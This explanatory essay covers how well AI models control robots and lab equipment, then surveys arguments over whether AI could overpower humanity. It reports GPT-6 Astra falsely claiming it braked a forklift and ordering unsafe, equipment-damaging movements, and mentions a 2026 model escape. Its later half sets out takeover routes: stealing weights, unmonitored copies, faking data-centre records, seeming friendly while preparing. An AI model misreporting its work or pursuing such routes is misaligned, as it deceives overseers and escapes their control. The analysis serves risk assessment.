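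In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks without human teams. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt and approved the commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest.

| | Time for the four tasks both human teams finished | Code written during the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 lines |
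| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 lines |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 lines |

Claude Opus 4.7 still failed to bring back the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but without enough control. In 2025, people brought the ball back with the hand-held controller after some practice, because they could see it drift and correct the dog straight away. Neither 2025 team managed to program the fetch, though a colleague with more robotics experience later did.

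The times come from only one human team of each kind, and the tasks with the big speedup were mostly software work, such as working out how to connect and reading the sensor data. The dog's own controller handled the walking. Project Fetch is therefore good evidence that a model can take over an unfamiliar machine within minutes, but little evidence that it can use the machine skilfully.

When Berman and colleagues had several models control a similar robot dog in an office, none could complete one loop of the hallways using the camera alone. Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged a small bin as out of the way, walked the dog into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast headed for a glass door because its target, a table, was reflected in it.

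### Nine models at the same table

Leet and colleagues compared nine general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between July and October 2026. Most of the researchers work at Robocurve, a company that evaluates AI models and robots. They ran some models at several settings, for a total of 15 versions. Each version tried each of six tasks 20 times, with at most 40 actions per trial. The tasks were stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe and closing it, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring toy fruit, and standing bottles upright.

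Each trial's score depended on the furthest stage the model reached, even if the model later undid the work. For example, putting one object in the safe scored 25%, and completing the full task scored 100%. GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials from video, including its own. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average, 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. The models rarely finished a whole task, so these averages mostly reflect steady partial progress.

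The weaker models mostly ran out of actions because they were bad at gripping. If one attempt to grip an object takes m actions and fails with probability f, a successful grip takes on average

m / (1 − f)

actions. Claude Opus 5 needed 6.7 actions to position its gripper and failed on 33% of attempts, which comes to about 10 actions for each success. With 40 actions it could expect about four successful grips and would have nothing left for moving the objects. (This assumes that every retry starts from the beginning, which is a little harsh.) GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing 64% of the time, compared with 32% to 39% for the best models at gripping.

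The stronger models were also better at checking their grip on the bowls. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so the arm had to pinch the thin wall, and the gripper gave the same reading whether it held the wall or nothing. The stronger models lifted the bowl slightly to check, while the weaker ones often misread the number and let go of a bowl they already held.

Speed and price vary a good deal between models. At its fastest setting, GPT-6 Astra completed a stage every 1.1 minutes at $4.51 per stage, so a four-stage task would cost about $18. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.38 per stage but took more than four minutes for each.

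### Can the trend continue?

To estimate the rate of progress, Leet and colleagues took the models that had set a new record when they came out and fitted a curve to their scores:

S = S₀ · 2^(t/53.9)

S₀ is the starting score and t is the number of days since the start, so the record score doubles every 53.9 days. When they recalculated the trend from random resamples of the trials, 95% of the doubling times fell between 36.1 and 59.5 days.

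If the curve continued, Gemini 4 Argon's 48.4% would become 100% after 56 days, before the end of December 2026, and about 200% two months later. A score can't go above 100%, so the growth has to slow down. For a capped score, it makes more sense to track the odds, S / (1 − S), which can grow without limit. Suppose the record had gone from 12% to 24% to 48%, doubling every 54 days (invented scores that follow the fitted trend). The odds would have risen from 0.14 to 0.32 to 0.92, or about 2.6-fold each time. At that rate, the next three scores would be 71%, 86% and 94%. Both curves fit the past scores well, but 54 days after the 48% score, the doubling curve predicts 96% and the odds curve predicts 71%.

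The highest achievable score may be below 100%. In the bottle task, the bottles were so far away that the arms had to stretch almost straight to reach them, which left few ways to turn the bottles upright. In the 180 bottle trials that Leet and colleagues examined, the models stood up one bottle in six trials and never stood up two. If models failed this task completely and did the other five perfectly, their average would be 83%.

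The trend also covers only four months and two to four releases from each company. Leaving out any one of the record-setting models moved the doubling time to between 44 and 61 days, so the fast growth doesn't depend on a single lucky result. But four months of data can't show when growth will slow. Even a perfect score would show success on only six tasks, all on one table.

### Better at choosing than at gripping

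General models can already beat specialised ones on some tests. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra 50 times on each of the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark and compared it with 40 published robot models. GPT-6 Astra came first, succeeding in 22.5% of attempts on average, against 19.3% for the best specialised model, DM0.5. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts with the same software, so the skill came from the model rather than the interface.

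The comparison was slightly unfair because the general models also received a written description of each task and its scoring. The results behind the average were also very uneven.

| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation with blocks | 40% | 0% |
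| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |
| Play a matching tile in a board game | 0% | 90% |

GPT-6 Astra did well on tasks where the main difficulty was deciding what to do, but badly where it was carrying out the action. In the tile game, it picked the right tile but never completed the task. Showing it one worked example lowered its success rate on a matched set of tasks from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example was given as pictures and positions, and to 12.9% when it was given as text.

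Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms but stopped because it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. One of the 33 trials they kept succeeded fully, but they describe these trials as a selective sample, so this is not a reliable success rate. The damage does show that success in simulation doesn't make a model safe to connect to a machine.

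Other tests found the same split between choosing the right object and handling it. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four general models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. On tasks that mainly tested whether a robot picks the right object, the models scored 86% to 99%. On general handling, such as pouring, scooping and opening doors, they scored 39% to 47%, while the leading specialised models scored 63% to 66%.

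*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined single movements in 12 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra stated its aim before each movement, and a second copy of the model judged whether the movement achieved it. Only 0.2% of the failed movements failed because the robot used the wrong object or did things in the wrong order. Most failures involved gripping, or lining things up in tasks with a tight fit. GPT-6 Astra recovered from 58% of its failed movements before the end of the attempt, and half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement.

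Specialised models are worse at this kind of recovery because one mistake can put the robot in a position that never occurred in their training data.

### Why the results differ so much

Most of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so comparing its scores shows how much the set-up matters. Two further studies gave it more freedom. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), it controlled real robot arms and could write and run its own programs as it worked. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested it on RoboWorld, a set of simulations of paid work and everyday activities, such as welding, pouring wine and driving a forklift.

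| Study | Robots | Method | Limit per attempt | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated | Direct control | 100 requests to the model | 22% full success |
| Leet and colleagues | Real | Direct control | 40 actions | 42.5% average mark at its "high" setting |
| Jia and colleagues | Real | Direct control and its own programs | 120 minutes | 80% success or more in seven of eight set-ups |
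| Aggarwal and Welleck | Simulated | Direct control and its own programs | Three hours | 0% on 25 test tasks, 24% on 25 easier ones |

Time explains much of the gap between the results of the two studies on real arms, which used the same make of arm. In Leet and colleagues' trials, the model usually knew what to do next and kept making progress until it ran out of actions or made a mistake it couldn't undo. They limited the number of actions because a robot that needs 20 minutes for a small job is not very useful. In the study by Jia and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra assembled eight parts into four pairs in 8 of 10 attempts, but a successful attempt took 37 minutes and cost about $17 on average. When they let the model send short sequences of movements together, it succeeded in all 5 attempts, and the averages fell to under 8 minutes and $4.

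Performance also depends on the tools and information a model has. Jia and colleagues gave the model a camera that measures distance, so it could calculate positions with a program instead of judging them by eye. Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a pointer that it could place on the camera image to read the distance to an object, and its success rate on ten simulated tasks rose from 6% to 32%. When Huang and colleagues removed the description of the gripper's size and shape, GPT-6 Astra completed seven of ten tasks instead of nine, and the average time doubled.

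Results on the same task can vary widely with the details of the test. All four general models scored zero at stacking simulated bowls in RoboColiseum because they kept failing to grip the rim. The same four models stacked real bowls in at least 70% of Leet and colleagues' trials. The two tests used different bowls, grippers and software, and simulated tasks are not always easier than real ones.

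The models scored 0% on RoboWorld partly because Aggarwal and Welleck wanted tasks that current models cannot do. They used AI agents to build both the tasks and the simulations. Many tasks also set a strict standard. One asks a robot to copy a coloured diagram of the Golden Gate Bridge onto a whiteboard, covering at least 90% of every part and leaving hardly any stray ink. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was far from passing, with an average partial credit of 0.06 out of 1 and no credit at all on 16 of the 25 tasks. RoboWorld is good evidence that these models are nowhere near able to do a tradesperson's job, but it doesn't show that they are useless for simpler jobs.

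Models also misreport what their robots did. GPT-6 Astra reported that it had stopped the forklift with the brake, but the forklift had reversed into a wall. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 systems that judge from video whether a robot has succeeded. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77; guessing would score 0.5. An agent that relies on such a judge would often continue with a job that had already gone wrong.

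The choice between general and specialised models may matter less in future, because general models can help train specialised ones. Aggarwal and Welleck had a general model write programs for two gift-box tasks in simulation, where the programs could read the exact position of every object. They then trained a small specialised model, π0.5, on 1,000 successful runs. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, which matched that of Claude Opus 5.5 controlling the robot directly, and it took about two minutes per task compared with Claude's 29. They have not tried it on a real robot.

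### Hands, batteries and repair

Better models will still be limited by the robots they control. A human hand has thousands of touch sensors, but the gripper in the bowl test could measure only how far open it was, so the model had to lift the bowl to find out whether the gripper was holding it. Hardware makers are working on touch sensing. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* describes a humanoid design that the chip company Nvidia announced in 2026, with a body from the Chinese firm Unitree and touch-sensitive hands from the Singaporean firm Sharpa.

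Robot hands that can do more can be harder to control. A simple gripper needs only one number, for how wide it opens. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated hand with 20 finger joints, it had to choose 20 angles for each hand. It never got a firm hold on a bowl, even with extra information about where the fingers were. Whole robots with more joints can also be harder to control. In RoboWorld's easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 35% of those with fixed arms, which have 8 to 16 joints, and on 20% with a wheeled robot, which has 20. With humanoids, which have about 40, it succeeded on one task of three, by making the robot kick a football into the goal while falling over, after working out that the robot couldn't stay upright.

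A fixed arm can plug into the wall, but a walking robot has to carry its power. Unitree advertises about two hours of battery life for its G1, one of the humanoids in RoboWorld. The robot arms used by Jia and colleagues took 51 minutes on average to fold a towel when the arms worked one at a time. At that pace, a G1 would fold two towels on one charge.

Robots also break and get stuck. Gemini 4 Argon took so long over each decision that the arms sometimes overheated from holding themselves up, which ended the trial. A fixed arm can't pick up a pen cap that has rolled off the table. In a factory, technicians repair the machines and put misplaced parts back. A model that operated robots without people would have to do this work with the same clumsy robots.

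### Laboratory machines

Agents already have more success with laboratory equipment, because the equipment handles the precise movements. A liquid-handling robot moves measured amounts of fluid between wells in a plastic plate, and its maker has fixed the position of every well, so a program only has to specify the wells and the volume. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to such a machine in a system called Coscientist, which planned and ran two well-known types of reaction, though people still carried the plates between machines. In RoboWorld's simulated titration, a robot arm has to turn a valve and stop within one drop of the point where the liquid turns pink, whereas an automatic titrator needs only a command. An agent in a well-equipped laboratory may therefore do a good deal without any dexterity, as long as somebody loads the samples, refills the chemicals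 and clears the jams. The common standard that Anthropic previewed in August for connecting agents to equipment would make more of these machines available.

### How many robots are there?

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, and about 4.7 million in use worldwide. That is roughly one robot for every 770 workers. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a fixed movement, such as welding the same joint on every car. Humanoids are far rarer, with about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia. Investment is growing. Chinese robotics companies raised $3.4 billion in venture funding in 2025, 42% more than American ones, according to The Next Web.

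Annual installations of industrial robots roughly doubled in the ten years to 2024. If they kept doubling every ten years, factories would need about 38 years to install 100 million robots, even if none wore out. That would be only one robot for every 36 of today's workers. Demand could speed this up, since carmakers already build tens of millions of much heavier machines a year. Robots that build robots could also speed it up, as writers on self-sufficient AI envision.

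## Could an AI with design skill and outside reach overpower people?

Writers who fear that an AI could defeat humanity don't expect it to begin with good robots. They expect it to acquire them along the way, or to invent something better. Their argument has changed over the years, but every version rests on four premises:

- An AI could do research and engineering better than people, or do far more of it.
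- It could get its designs built.
- It could hold money, computers and factories that people were unable to shut down.
- It would have a motive to act against people.

The argument that AIs would want to overpower people is that developers train them to succeed at tasks but can't choose exactly which goals the training produces, and people would get in the way of many of those goals. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets this argument aside in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, and asks only who would win if AIs tried. Evidence about design tools, hired workers and robots can help answer that question.

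### Winning by being cleverer

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. A week would give it about 19,000 years of thinking time. Waiting for people to build things would be unbearably slow, so it would look for a way to change the physical world at something like its own speed. Yudkowsky guessed that it would use molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines made of individual molecules that could copy themselves. The AI would work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins by courier and use them as the first parts. He thought this might take about a week, but stressed that he had made up the scenario and that a smarter mind might find a better one. The AI would combine small abilities into a large one, as a hacker combines several minor flaws to take over a computer.

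Part of Yudkowsky's scenario has happened. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold began to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately, but the world did not change dramatically within a week. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a narrow program and he was writing about a general mind. It does suggest that protein folding was a smaller part of the difficulty than his scenario implied. Biologists who design a new protein on a computer still have to make it and test whether it works. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's earlier, mistaken claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

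Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) relies less on any single scenario. Bostrom describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control. An AI has one of them only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation at that kind of work. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists them:

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
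|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving itself |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping control |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

An AI with one superpower might use it to gain the others. For example, an AI that was good enough at AI research could teach itself social skills. In Bostrom's story, the AI first helps researchers improve it, then takes over the work itself. It prepares in secret while seeming friendly, and acts openly when it is strong enough. Bostrom calls the lead it needs for this a decisive strategic advantage. An AI could do terrible harm with much less, for instance in an attack that wrecked both civilisation and the AI.

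The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom moves too easily from intelligence to power. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since an elephant is much cleverer than a mouse but has no particular power over mice. One reader in the reading group replied that early humans, unlike chimpanzees, spread over the whole planet. Others credited this more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brains.

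In the comments on his newsletter, Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that Europeans conquered the Americas with diseases and the guns they brought with them, not by being cleverer. Without any modern tools, he says, they would have needed decades to make a gun. An AI would start with most of the world's written knowledge but none of its tools. The two sides mainly disagree about how quickly it could turn that knowledge into tools.

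Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI with design skill and outside reach would overpower people quickly, because chips switch far faster than neurons, an AI can copy itself in minutes, and it might use science nobody yet knows. Kraus (2025) reviews their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The book compares the contest to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. In its story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), runs a copy that nobody monitors and gets into biology laboratories. It starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

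At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But skill at mathematics doesn't bring skill at handling objects, and the best general models of autumn 2026 could not reliably put a tube in a rack with a robot arm. An AI could therefore be far ahead of people at one kind of research and still far behind them at ordinary physical work, which the Sable story doesn't lead readers to expect.

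Kraus points out that Sable could have failed at every obstacle it gets past. If a plan has ten steps and each works nine times in ten (an invented figure), the whole plan works 35% of the time. Yudkowsky answers that a clever AI whose path is blocked takes another. With three separate plans like this, the chance that at least one works is 72%. But a failed attempt may alert people and make the next one harder, so this estimate depends heavily on whether anyone notices the failures.

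### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still win, because there could be so many of them. He starts from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing an AI would need to match a person at any work done on a computer. He assumes that training such an AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing that went into training could then instead run copies for

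10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, equal in number to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could find ways to run more copies on the same computers. Karnofsky thinks this might soon lead to billions of copies.

The result is a ratio, so it changes a great deal with the inputs. If better methods cut the computation needed for training to 10^27 operations but left the computation needed to run each copy unchanged, the same calculation would give 300,000 copies, about the number of people a large company employs. A developer could still run more copies by using more computers than it trained on, but it would have to own or rent them.

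Adding workers also speeds up research less than many other kinds of work, because some steps have to wait for others. The world has roughly 10 million researchers, so 300 million copies would be a thirtyfold increase. If the speed of research rises with the square root of the number of researchers, which is a simple assumption and not a measured law, research would go about 5.5 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines this limit for AI research. In its model, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely, and the outcome depends on how quickly people or AIs find ways to split up the work.

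These limits weaken the claim that a crowd of AIs would quickly invent overwhelming weapons. They weaken the rest of Karnofsky's case less, because trading, hacking and persuading strangers are easier to do in parallel than research is.

### Hiding a computer and hiding a factory

Karnofsky admits that people could switch off servers, and that if AIs openly turned against everyone, armies could attack the few places where most of the computers are. He therefore thinks the AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers, do research and make equipment. Human allies whom the AIs had paid, deceived or threatened might rent it for them. The AIs might instead take over a company's data centre and fake the records so that they appeared to be working for the company. Or they might already operate enough drones to defend some territory, or they might make a deal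 with a government.

His figures show how big such a place would be. A common data-centre chip does about 10^15 operations a second, enough to run ten copies at his assumed speed, and draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the cooling.

| Copies | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 130 kilowatts |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 130 megawatts |
| 300 million | 30 million | 39 gigawatts |

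A customer could rent 100 chips without attracting attention. But 100,000 chips use as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes, and the full 300 million copies would use more than Britain. So a small group of AIs could hide almost anywhere, but a population large enough to rival humanity could hide only in data centres that people had already built to run AI. Faking records is therefore the most important of Karnofsky's routes.

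Factories are harder to conceal. Lee asks what a hostile AI could do with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million online workers. Most rich countries require a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet whoever runs it. Skilled recruits would realize they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. A factory on a deserted island would first need a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Scattered workshops could make small arms, but Lee thinks a global war needs heavy equipment that they couldn't produce.

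One of his readers replied that an AI doesn't need loyal conspirators if it can subvert systems that millions of people already obey. Warehouse workers pick and pack the items that software assigns them, and drivers follow the routes on their map apps. Lee called these good examples, but he couldn't see how traffic jams and swarms of toy drones would lead to world conquest. He agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them.

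In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies put AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and let them run cars, robots and military drones. The AIs behave well until they have a real chance of winning together. They don't need a secret arms factory because they already control these machines. Lee's objections, which are strong against an AI that has to build its army from nothing, are weak against one that people have already armed.

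### Could AIs manage without people?

Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies with an analogy. If hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, he says, we should be worried. Unlike those people, though, AIs run on machines that humans power, cool and repair. An AI needs little physical help to do damage, but it would need a great deal to keep running once the people it harmed were gone.

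Cotra makes this dependence precise in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, by defining a self-sufficient AI population as AIs and machines that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to maintain power stations and buildings. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, etch chips and build data centres to put them in, and later replace whatever ran out. An AI that killed everyone before AIs were self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

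AIs' self-sufficiency depends on the equipment companies have installed as well as on what the AIs can do. If people still ran the power stations by hand and then died, even a very capable AI might not get enough robots working before the power failed. Cotra also says that AIs might take over and stay in control while still relying on people for physical work, so they may not need to be self-sufficient unless humans go extinct.

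In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation in a sector. A sector is adequate when machines could just about keep it going without people, however badly. Farming isn't adequate, because its tractors would sit still without people. At parity, losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people would. At supremacy, people only get in the way, as they do when they help a computer play chess. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy, and might reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. AIs that could learn physical skills quickly would then spread through the mines, factories and power stations that support AI. By the time those reach supremacy, she says, it would be trivial for AIs to take over if they wanted to.

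In 2026 Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, and Lee debated how soon AI could become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

**Robot bodies.** Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. He says dancing is easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated, suggested that robots might make up for poor touch with other sensors, just as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

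Project Fetch gives Cotra some support. People using a hand-held controller got the robot dog to bring back a ball, and Claude failed with the same dog, so the limit there was control rather than the robot's body. But the dog moved the ball by nudging it, so the test gives little evidence about robot hands.

Lee's best example of the difficulty of maintaining robots is Starship's wheeled robot, which delivers lunches at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, it seemed to work well, and he expected to see it everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects the cost of making them reliable and keeping them running. People can work for decades and heal from minor injuries, but a humanoid robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying, even if it does its tasks well. Cotra said less about this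 than about the other disagreements.

Lee told Cotra that he would mostly accept a trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year, since costs fall predictably as output grows. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots.

If yearly shipments kept doubling from the 13,000 humanoids of 2025 and none of the robots broke, there would be about 27 million after ten years, 100 million after twelve and a billion after fifteen. This roughly matches Lee's range. Cotra thinks millions of robots might be enough, which the same doubling would supply within her ten years. So they disagree less about growth than about how many robots an AI society needs and whether current models are good enough to start counting the years now.

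**Undocumented know-how.** Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong and nobody has written them all down. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that smarter AIs could recover the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

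Researchers did fill such gaps in GKN's written procedure, but the experts were there to ask. After an extinction they wouldn't be.

Cotra and Lee both think there are possible routes other than robots. Cotra takes seriously the chance that very capable AIs in a data centre would direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines, without needing humanoid robots. Lee says enough smart AI would probably find some way, but might need a different kind of technology and decades to develop it.

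### A society with an AI in its ear

Both think a weaker milestone would come sooner. An AI might run everything while people wearing cameras and earpieces did the physical work on its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would still be needed. Cotra suggests that with millions of robots, a few thousand people might handle the remaining work. Lee thinks that is far too low, because the remaining work is spread all over the world. If a machine in a Chilean mine can do 99% of a job, somebody still has to be in Chile for the other 1%. His guesses range from millions to hundreds of millions. Cotra thinks keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people.

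The number of people an AI needs matters because people can refuse. An AI that depends on ten million workers has to keep a whole society cooperating, and a strike could stop it. If it needs only a few hundred, it could bribe or frighten people into helping, or find some who are sincerely on its side. Cotra wants researchers to map everyone who keeps AI running and track how the total changes. Nobody has done this, so her estimate and Lee's are both guesses. The workers an agent can hire online today don't settle the matter, since they run single errands and often fail to turn up.

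### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work of making more robots, their number could grow very fast. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, discuss this in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough note. They expect the explosion to start after AI has begun to automate its own research, because physical tasks are harder to automate than mental ones. They also expect it to go more slowly at first, partly because building robots and factories takes longer than copying a program.

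In the first stage, AIs direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions would make workers about twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply physical output roughly tenfold. The first two probably overlap, since well-managed firms also tend to have the best workers, so the real figure may be lower. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and in the third, molecular machines like those Yudkowsky imagined take over the work.

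To guess how fast robots could double at first, Davidson and Hadshar compare what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The paper gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output went into more factories and machines, their total value would double in about two years. They think clever AI management could shorten this to about a year.

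Their other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night at twice the usual human pace. At ordinary American wages it would earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. They raise this to between one and two years to allow for building the factories. In one appendix they conclude "a few years" instead, so the starting speed is uncertain by a factor of two or three. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

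Robots would multiply faster as their numbers grew, because products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, and robots that are half as expensive to make can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings. The world has about one industrial robot for every 770 workers, so it would take 9.6 doublings to reach one for each worker. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, a middle value, it would halve about three times along the way.

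| Assumption | Years to one robot per worker |
|---|---|
| Doubling every six years, as recently | 58 |
| Doubling every two years | 19 |
| Doubling every year | 10 |
| Doubling in one year at first, with the time halving after every three doublings | 5 |

With the time halving like this, the first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. However many doublings one adds, the total never exceeds

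3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

In theory, the number of robots would become infinite within six years. Growth has to hit a limit before then, and Davidson and Hadshar put that limit at a doubling time of days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats breed.

Lee's worry about repair belongs in this calculation, and the paper leaves it out. The value a factory adds in a year takes no account of wear. If robots last L years on average and would double every D years without wear, the true doubling time is

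D / (1 − 1.44 D/L)

If the number of robots would double every year without wear, but each robot lasts three years, the number actually doubles every 1.9 years, and the ten years in the table become about 18. If the robots last less than 17 months, they wear out faster than they can replace themselves and the explosion never starts.

Energy is another limit. A solar panel takes roughly a year to produce the energy that went into making it. If every panel's output went into making more panels, the number of panels could double only about every eight months. Doubling every week would need panels that took 1/36 as much energy to make. Robots could take electricity from other users, but not for many doublings.

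Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would limit how fast robots multiply, because shortages have never capped economic growth. People found substitutes and better ways to mine, but they had decades to do it, in economies that grew a few per cent a year. A mine that takes three years to open doesn't limit robots to doubling every three years, since the builders could open eight times as many mines in each round, enough for robots to double every year. But they would have to start on those mines long before they had the robots to work them. The paper also warns that one slow input with no good substitute, such as some kind of factory, could hold back everything else.

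A fast explosion could give one state the decisive advantage that Bostrom described. Suppose a country has a tenth of the world's robots and doubles them every year, while the others double theirs every six years. It would have more robots than all the others combined in under four years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the entire world this way. The same growth would replace the human workers that an AI with its own aims depends on, and Davidson and Hadshar say that a faster explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner.

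### Balance of power, warning signs and untestable stories

A common reply is that many companies and governments will have AIs and could use them to stop one that went wrong. Kraus notes that there might be billions of highly competent agents by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. Karnofsky answers that this helps only if the other AIs are on our side, and that if AIs cooperate with one another, their total strength against humans is what matters. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people wouldn't know how to steer any of them well enough. Kraus thinks steering may be easier than that, and that it needn't be perfect to prevent a worldwide conspiracy among AIs.

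Much depends on how different the AIs are. Systems that companies trained separately, with different methods, are less likely to share a hidden aim than millions of copies of one model. If a handful of models do most of the world's work, a balance of power among their copies gives much less protection than the number of copies suggests. Anthropic found that its models did not work with other agents in the test incidents of 2026, but this is only mildly reassuring because they had little opportunity or reason to do so.

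Critics also expect warning signs. Kraus finds it implausible that Sable's developers do no real safety testing, that intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and that nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks." Karnofsky expects warnings as well, but compares the danger to a revolution, in which people go quickly from grumbling to fighting once they see they might win. He predicts that scattered incidents before then won't make the world stop using AI.

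The test incidents partly support each view. The companies identified their own models as the cause, unlike the agencies in the Sable story. But Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper report. OpenAI disclosed its models' escape in July and released a more capable model in September.

The most basic complaint is that the argument can't be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence and isn't. They have a stake in this, since they are answering critics who say that their company, Mechanize, will help to destroy the world. But Collier, who has no such stake, also objects in *More Was Possible* that the book doesn't fully explain its premises. A reader who defended the book replied to Barnett and colleagues that it is unfair to insist on empirical evidence and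 ignore other kinds.

Defenders can also point to chess. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves, so being unable to describe how an AI would win doesn't show that it wouldn't. But the chess prediction is safe because the program has won many games under the same rules. No AI has a similar record against a civilisation, and it would face obstacles that chess doesn't have, such as power cuts, permits and robot breakdowns.

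Parts of the argument can be tested before it is too late, and some writers have started to do so. In the series *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale sets out to assess how plausible the routes to domination are, one at a time. Cotra and Lee each said what would change their minds. Cotra would move her forecast for the robot route to a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next few years. Scores on the tabletop tasks rose quickly in 2026, which suggests that it hasn't stagnated yet. She also wants to see machines take over more of the work in chip factories and power stations.

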